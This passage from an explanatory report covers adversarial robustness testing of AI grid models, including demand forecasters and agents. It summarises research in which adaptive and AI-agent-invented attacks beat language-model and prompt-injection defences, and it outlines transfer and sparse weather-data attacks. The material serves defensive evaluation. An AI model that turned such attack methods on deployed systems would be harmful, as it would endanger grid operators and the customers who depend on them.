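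*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns testers against running existing attacks with their default settings, because researchers tuned those settings to beat older defences. Trying to tailor the attack to the defence may not be enough either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences, although most of the designers had tried to tailor attacks to them. They concluded that tailored attacks "cannot be automated".

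That conclusion has not lasted. A tool described in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) found 3.0 to 50.8 per cent more successful attacks than the standard software on 10 of 24 defended models, and did about as well or better on the others. In early 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues) counted more than thirty published defences that later researchers had shown to be ineffective, but the best AI agent tested could break only 21 per cent of the real-world defences. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had invented attacks on language models that beat earlier automated methods. The paper argues that anyone evaluating a defence should now, at a minimum, test it this way.

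Defences for language models have followed the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. *AutoDojo* (2026) covers ten defences for AI agents and also finds that fixed tests often overestimate them. Fixed attacks also made some privacy defences against data reconstruction look better than they were, according to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026).

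Fixed attacks are still worth running. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), they did better than tailored attacks in eight of 24 combinations of attack and defence. A tester should run both and keep the worse result for each model.

If Mjölnir offers every user the same set of attacks, comparisons will be easy to repeat, but vendors will be able to tune their models to resist those particular attacks. DOE has not said whether users can add their own. A buyer should at least ask each vendor what defences its model contains and whether anyone has designed an attack specifically against those defences.

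### Attacks that transfer between models

An attack built for one model often works on another. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* assumes an attacker who cannot see or even query a utility's forecaster but has past data of the same kind. The attacker trains a substitute model on those data, works out which false temperatures would mislead it, and feeds those temperatures to the real forecaster. In the experiment, the real forecaster became very inaccurate, so keeping a model secret offers only limited protection.

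Transfer can also make a comparison unfair. If a tester builds the attacks on model A and replays them on model B, B has an advantage because nobody has searched for its worst case. This may partly explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 did better against replayed messages than against new ones in the simulated nuclear control room. The tester should search separately for each model, then try each model's attacks on the other. If a borrowed attack does more damage than any attack found by searching on the model itself, that search was too weak.

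Shared weaknesses matter to a utility that wants a second model as a backup. If A and B failed independently, they would both fail on about 2 of the 200 days (0.06 × 0.15 × 200 = 1.8), but they both fail on 8. The same hot days are difficult for both models, and the same false temperature pushes both forecasts down.

### Rankings that change with the bound

A is more robust than B when the attacker can change the temperature by 2 °C, but not at every bound. The figures here are for a hot day on which each model was already too low by its typical error:

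| Change allowed | A's shortfall | B's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 MW | 15 MW |
| 0.5 °C | 26 MW | 25 MW |
| 1 °C | 32 MW | 35 MW |
| 2 °C | 44 MW | 55 MW |

Model B is better up to a bound of about 0.6 °C, and model A is better beyond that. Each vendor could therefore truthfully advertise its own model as the more robust one by choosing a bound that favors it.

Scionis and colleagues found many such changes in ranking among image classifiers. When they varied a limit on the overall size of the change to an image, 17 of 20 models moved at least five places. When they varied a limit on the change to each pixel, all ten models tested on a harder set of images moved at least two places. Only one pair of those ten swapped places above the standard limit, which suggests that most of the movement happened at smaller limits.

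The models' rankings also depended on the type of limit placed on the attacker. The model that ranked first of 20 when the attacker could change every pixel slightly ranked in the bottom half under the three other types of limit, including one on the number of pixels changed. A forecaster that uses customers' meter readings could have a similar weakness, coping with small errors in every reading but failing when an attacker makes large changes to a few.

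Scionis and colleagues propose a score that covers all the bounds. They plot the share of correct answers against the size of the attack and measure the area under the curve. They divide that area by the area for an imaginary model that resists attack on each image as well as the best real model does. This removes the choice of a single bound, but the score depends on which other models are in the comparison, and it gives weight to attacks a particular user may never face. If the utility averaged the shortfalls of A and B over every bound from 0 to 3 °C, A would come out better, at 38 MW against 45 MW for B. But if its staff reliably caught any change above 0.5 °C, B would still be the better choice. Scionis and colleagues likewise advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

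### One score or several

A single score has advantages for a buyer. A utility can write it into a contract, and if the utility chooses the measure before the test, vendors cannot pick the bound that makes their models look best. The utility can also compare this year's version of a model with last year's, if the test stays the same.

The Department of Energy disagrees in its post on Stormbreaker. Users are meant to test many configurations and environments instead of relying on "a single static threshold". For agents, this is the stronger argument, because a new tool can reverse two models' ranking, as happened in CritBench.

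A single score suits a forecaster with fixed inputs better. The utility in the example could use the failure rate at its own 2 °C bound as the score, report it with its interval, and repeat the test at 1 °C and 3 °C. If A stays ahead at all three bounds, the choice of bound hardly matters. If the order changes, the utility can't say which model is more robust until it decides how far it trusts its staff to catch a false temperature.

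## Judging the effect on the grid and deciding whether to deploy

A utility can judge the danger of an attacked forecast by using it in a simulation of the decision it normally informs, such as which power stations to start, and checking how that decision would turn out at the true demand. Many errors don't harm the grid. The false forecast may lead to the same decision as the true one, spare capacity may cover the mistake, or operators may see demand rising and correct the schedule in time.

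### From a wrong forecast to a shortage

The simulation has four steps:

1. Take pairs of forecasts from the evasion test, one clean and one attacked, for the same day.
2. Give each forecast to the scheduling software and record which power stations it would start.
3. Hold each schedule fixed and simulate the day with the demand that actually occurred.
4. Compare the two outcomes, including any shortage, the cost and any overloaded lines.

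Suppose the utility with the example forecaster gets 910 MW from large power stations and can add gas turbines of 50 MW each. It starts enough turbines to cover the forecast plus its 50 MW reserve. The clean forecast is 1,000 MW, but demand turns out to be 1,020 MW. In the attacked cases, the attacker lowers yesterday's peak by 1 per cent as well as changing the temperature:

| Temperature lowered by | Forecast | Forecast plus reserve | Capacity started | Result at 1,020 MW |
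|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,000 MW | 1,050 MW | 1,060 MW (3 turbines) | 40 MW spare |
| 2 °C | 970.72 MW | 1,020.72 MW | 1,060 MW (3 turbines) | 40 MW spare |
| 3 °C | 958.72 MW | 1,008.72 MW | 1,010 MW (2 turbines) | 10 MW short |

The 2 °C attack has no effect that day, because the utility starts the same three turbines either way. The 3 °C attack causes it to leave one off. Comparing each attack with the clean run avoids blaming the attacker for a shortfall that would have happened anyway. For example, if one of the three turbines failed to start, the utility would be 10 MW short with or without the 2 °C attack.

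The utility may also have time to correct for a low forecast. Operators who see at noon that demand is already above the forecast can start the third turbine before the evening peak if it takes half an hour, but they will be too late if the only spare plant needs twelve hours. The simulation should therefore include start-up times and any forecast updates during the day, although an update that uses the same false weather feed will contain the same error.

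Models that do not produce forecasts need different simulations. An AI fault detector that misses a short circuit may do little harm if an ordinary protective relay cuts off the line anyway. For an AI agent that can operate equipment, the tester has to carry out the agent's actions on a simulated network and calculate the resulting voltages and power flows.

### Attacked forecasts after a blackout

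A grid has the least room for error when operators are restoring it after an outage. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience of Three-phase Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Adversarial Attack*, tested how false demand forecasts would affect that restoration.

The team used two neural networks that forecast the demand of individual buildings from the previous 72 hours of demand and weather. The attacker could alter four weather variables, 288 hourly values in total. A standard repeated gradient search altered all 72 values of one variable. The team's own attack looked for the values that mattered most and altered only those. With just 12 changes, it did more damage than the standard search in all 14 combinations of building type and model. A utility that compares only daily average temperatures could easily miss such a change.

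The test network was a modified version of the IEEE 123-node feeder, a standard model of a local distribution network. After the simulated blackout, the planning software divided the network into four microgrids, small networks that can run by themselves, and reconnected customers in up to four stages. Power came through two kinds of inverter, the electronics that connect sources such as solar panels and batteries to the grid. Grid-following inverters delivered a fixed amount of power set by the plan. Each microgrid also had one grid-forming inverter, which set the voltage and frequency and had to absorb any difference between the plan and the real demand.

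The plan also had to allow for the surge when power returns and fridges and air conditioners all start at once. In the model, homes reconnected in the morning initially draw 2.33 times their normal demand, and the excess fades over the following minutes.

Chao and colleagues attacked the forecasts at seven connection points, let the software make a plan from them, and then checked whether the plan would work with the unaltered forecasts, which they treated as the true demand. One microgrid came back completely. The other three failed at the second or third stage:

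| Microgrid and stage | Demand in the plan | True demand | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microgrid 4, stage 1 | 648 kW | 669 kW | 21 kW (3.1%) | Restored |
| Microgrid 4, stage 2 | 2,822 kW | 2,844 kW | 22 kW (0.8%) | Failed |
| Microgrid 2, stage 3 | 3,004 kW | 3,013 kW | 9 kW (0.3%) | Failed |
| Microgrid 3, stage 3 | 1,469 kW | 1,475 kW | 6 kW (0.4%) | Failed |

An evasion test that reported only the forecast error would have ranked these four cases in the wrong order, because the largest percentage error did no damage while a gap of 6 kW stopped a restoration. In the first stage, the grid-forming inverter only has to stay below its maximum output. From the second stage on, a ramping limit also caps how much its output can change between stages, so that the frequency does not fall too far.

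The paper's evidence on voltage is weaker. The abstract lists voltage violations among the failures, but the results table contains only failures to balance supply and demand, which the paper attributes to the ramping limit and a lack of spare generation.

A failure in this experiment means only that the plan broke a rule in the simulation. In microgrid 4, the grid-forming inverter's output rose by 21 kW to meet a gap of 22 kW, which left it 1 kW short. A real crew might handle that by leaving one building disconnected a little longer. Chao and colleagues warn that a second blackout could follow, but they did not simulate one. Their account of the experiment also omits the perturbation bound, so a utility cannot tell whether its own checks would have caught the false weather data.

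The attack did not change the planned order for reconnecting customers. Only the planned power outputs were wrong, which suggests that a utility could protect a restoration plan without replacing the forecaster. Chao and colleagues recommend drawing more power from the grid-following inverters in the early stages so that the grid-forming ones keep some capacity free. They also recommend planning explicitly for uncertain forecasts.

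### The verdict on the example forecaster

Without a full simulation, a utility can add the forecaster's clean error to the worst shift from the evasion test and compare the total with its reserve. This is slightly pessimistic, because turbines come in fixed sizes and the utility usually starts more capacity than it needs. For the example forecaster, with yesterday's peak open to a 1 per cent change throughout:

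| Temperature bound | Clean error | Worst shift | Total | Compared with the 50 MW reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 20 MW | 17.28 MW | 37.28 MW | 12.72 MW to spare |
| 2 °C | 20 MW | 29.28 MW | 49.28 MW | 0.72 MW to spare |
| 3 °C | 20 MW | 41.28 MW | 61.28 MW | 11.28 MW short |

The model passes at 2 °C and fails at 3 °C, with the exact limit at 2.06 °C. The verdict therefore depends on whether staff investigate every difference above 2 °C. The utility can check this with a drill, planting a few false temperatures in a copy of the feed. If staff miss three out of ten, an attacker has a fair chance of getting a larger change past them, and the utility should use the result for 3 °C.

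Even a firm 2 °C limit would leave the model too close to failure. The 20 MW clean error is typical, and some days are worse. The forecaster failed on 12 of the 200 past days the utility tested, even though the attacker in that test could change only the temperature. The 0.72 MW margin is smaller than the uncertainty in any of the numbers used to calculate it, so the utility should not count this as a pass.

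### Choices after a test

A utility can respond in several ways, and some of them combine well:

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy as it is | The model passes with room to spare, including at a bound somewhat larger than expected | Someone has to notice when the conditions of the test change |
| Limit it to advice | A person has time and independent information to judge each output | People come to trust it and stop checking |
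| Add input checks | The attack needs large or implausible changes | More false alarms to investigate |
| Add a fallback | A simpler method is good enough for a few days | The fallback may use the same false data |
| Retrain | The model is too sensitive to an input nobody can protect | Usually a larger clean error, and a new round of tests |
| Reject | No affordable change gives a safe margin, or the vendor won't allow proper tests | The utility loses whatever the model was good at |

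Limiting a model to advice works well for an agent that proposes opening a circuit breaker, because an engineer can check the network and refuse. It does little for the example forecaster, because an operator who sees 971 MW instead of 1,000 MW has no obvious reason to object. The lower figure is ordinary for a warm day.

A better remedy is to buy a second weather forecast and always use the warmer of the two temperatures. An attacker who controls only one feed could then lower the demand forecast only through yesterday's peak, and by at most 5.28 MW, however far they changed the temperature. The demand forecast would tend to be slightly high, so the utility would burn some extra fuel. An attacker could also waste the utility's money by raising one of the temperatures, but the utility is mainly concerned about a shortage. This remedy fails if both weather companies get their data from the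 same source, so the utility should ask about that before paying for the second forecast.

Retraining is worth considering if the utility trusts neither its staff's checks nor its weather suppliers. Suppose adversarial training halves the worst shift and raises the clean error to 23 MW, in line with the published results for load forecasters. The total at 3 °C would then be about 44 MW, which the reserve can cover.

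The utility could also keep the model as it is and hold about 12 MW more reserve to cover the 3 °C attack. At an invented price of $10 per megawatt for each hour, the extra reserve costs $2,880 a day, so the utility might hold it only during heatwaves.

Rejecting the model does not remove the risk if its replacement uses the same inputs. False data in the weather feed can distort a spreadsheet's demand forecast just as easily, and probably nobody has tested the spreadsheet.

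### What official guidance recommends

The fullest official advice on whether to deploy is the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partner agencies. It is voluntary and predates Mjölnir by four months.

The agencies describe a gradual approach to testing. Operators start on equipment set aside for tests, where simple simulations can be repeated quickly, and move to more realistic systems as the AI matures, including real hardware that is not in service. They should try the AI in production only after that, and should treat that trial as a further stage of testing. Testing an uploaded model at Mjölnir would come near the beginning of this sequence. CISA also recommends regular test attacks on AI systems already in use, but the agencies set no pass mark, so each utility has to decide how much error under attack it can accept.

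The agencies advise against letting AI actively control OT without a person in the loop. Problems can escalate before operators notice them, so the agencies suggest building in points where a person has to intervene. They also acknowledge that human supervision has limits, since staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually, and frequent false alarms distract them. They therefore recommend training people to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or a voltage reading.

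To make systems fail safely, the agencies want operators to set thresholds in advance for returning to conventional automation or manual control. They also want operators to document how to bypass or replace the AI and to include its failure in their emergency plans. For the example utility, the threshold could be two consecutive days on which the forecast is more than 40 MW too low. The rule needs to name the method that takes over so that operators don't have to choose one during a heatwave.

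A utility that buys its models can use the guidance as a list of contract terms. The agencies want vendors to say where AI is embedded in a product, to let the operator switch AI features off, and to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. Under the last of these terms, a vendor would have to pass on a bad result from Mjölnir. The testbed's own published terms don't require that.

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations likewise treats AI as a support for control-room operators, who remain responsible for the grid. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, similarly describes systems that give operators recommendations so that they can decide faster. Faster decisions are useful, but they leave less time to question a false recommendation. A utility should therefore test the operator and the model together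 by showing operators a mix of true and attacked outputs at the pace of a real shift.

### Whether US law requires a test

No federal rule appears to require a utility to test an AI model against attack before using it, and none gives formal weight to a result from Mjölnir. Using the testbed and following the CISA guidance are both voluntary.

NERC's mandatory CIP standards come closest, since they require utilities to assess the vulnerabilities of their most important computer systems, but those assessments concern matters such as open network ports and unpatched software. A forecasting model on a perfectly secured server could still be easy to mislead with a false temperature. *AI in the Control Room*, a blog post from the compliance-training company HSI, argues that the standards' drafters did not have self-learning or frequently updated AI in mind. The point is fair, although HSI has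 an interest in telling utilities that compliance is complicated. The standards don't specify who at a utility should approve a model that changes every month.

States have done a little more. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires a company whose critical infrastructure is controlled by AI to write a risk management policy that takes recognised frameworks into account, but it does not require an adversarial test.

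A test result can still matter legally. After an outage, a utility may have to convince a state regulator that its decisions were reasonable. A report from a national laboratory would help if its threat model matched how the utility used the AI model, but it would hurt the utility's case if it showed a weakness that the utility then ignored.

### New York's audit

On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into how electricity, gas and water utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). Utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to file a complete inventory of their uses of AI. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will judge against commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance.

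The commission's reasons overlap with those for adversarial testing. The commission described AI systems as susceptible to "cybersecurity attacks, and functional brittleness", along with invented facts, bias and privacy problems, according to Utility Dive. Regulators noted that New York utilities already use AI to predict outages and electricity use. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, said it also uses AI to find equipment problems before they affect customers.

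The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year and identify each model as generative AI or classical machine learning. National Grid said it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing policies for protecting customer data.

The order defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Even the example forecaster's short formula would probably belong in the inventory. CISA focuses more narrowly on machine learning, language models and agents, though it says its advice may also suit traditional statistical models.

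The commission has asked utilities to describe their AI and how they manage it. Neither news report mentions a requirement to test models against attack. But once a regulator knows which models a utility depends on, it can ask how they perform under attack, and a utility that has already tested them will be able to answer.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for some of these systems. It classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider of such a system must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, design it so that a person can override or stop it, and protect it against attacks that exploit its weaknesses. The act names poisoned training data, inputs designed to mislead the model, and attacks on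 confidentiality, which are close to the three kinds of attack that researchers distinguish. It also mentions backup plans as a way to make a system robust.

Many grid models fall outside these rules because the act counts something as a safety component only if it directly protects infrastructure, people or property, and the infrastructure can function without it. A system that detects a fallen power line and cuts the current would probably qualify, but a demand forecaster probably would not, even though a bad forecast can contribute to a shortage.

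The act also does not require an outside laboratory for this category. The provider normally carries out the assessment itself, so a Mjölnir result could support the provider's paperwork but would have no special status.

The high-risk requirements were originally to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. A vendor that sells in both Europe and the United States should check the date in force before planning its tests, and could then use the same tests to answer American customers' questions.

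### When to test again

A result describes one version of a model, under one threat model, in one set of operating conditions. When any of these changes, the utility has to repeat at least part of the work:

| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The utility retrains the model or the vendor updates it | The evasion test and, if the training data changed, the leakage tests |
| An input comes from a new supplier or over a different network | The threat model, then the evasion test |
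| Staff change an input check or stop following it | The evasion test with the new bound |
| The utility changes its reserve | Only the comparison with the reserve |
| The clean error grows | The clean error, the comparison with the reserve and, if the cause is unclear, a check for tampering |
| Software begins to act on the output without a person | The model's ranking, the threat model and the grid simulation |
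| An AI agent gets a new language model, tool or set of instructions | The agent's tests in the new configuration |
| Researchers publish a stronger attack | The evasion test with that attack |
| An intruder reaches the model or its data | The backdoor search and a check of the training data, before further use |

The clean error can grow even when nobody has changed the model, so its growth is the easiest change to overlook. CISA calls this drift. Suppose a data centre that uses a constant 40 MW opens in the example utility's area. The formula multiplies yesterday's peak by 0.55, so it includes only 22 MW of the new demand, and every forecast after the first day is 18 MW lower than it should be. On a day when the forecast would already have been 20 MW too low, the error becomes 38 MW. The utility can still cover that from its reserve, but even the 1 °C attack would now cause a shortage.

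Some repeat tests take seconds because they need no new attack. If the example utility cut its reserve from 50 MW to 45 MW, it could see from the existing results that the model now fails at 2 °C. A vendor's update to a neural network requires a new search for the worst-case inputs, because they may have changed. For a model that changes every month, the utility could run an automatic evasion test in-house each time and return to a shared testbed such as Mjölnir only after a major redesign.
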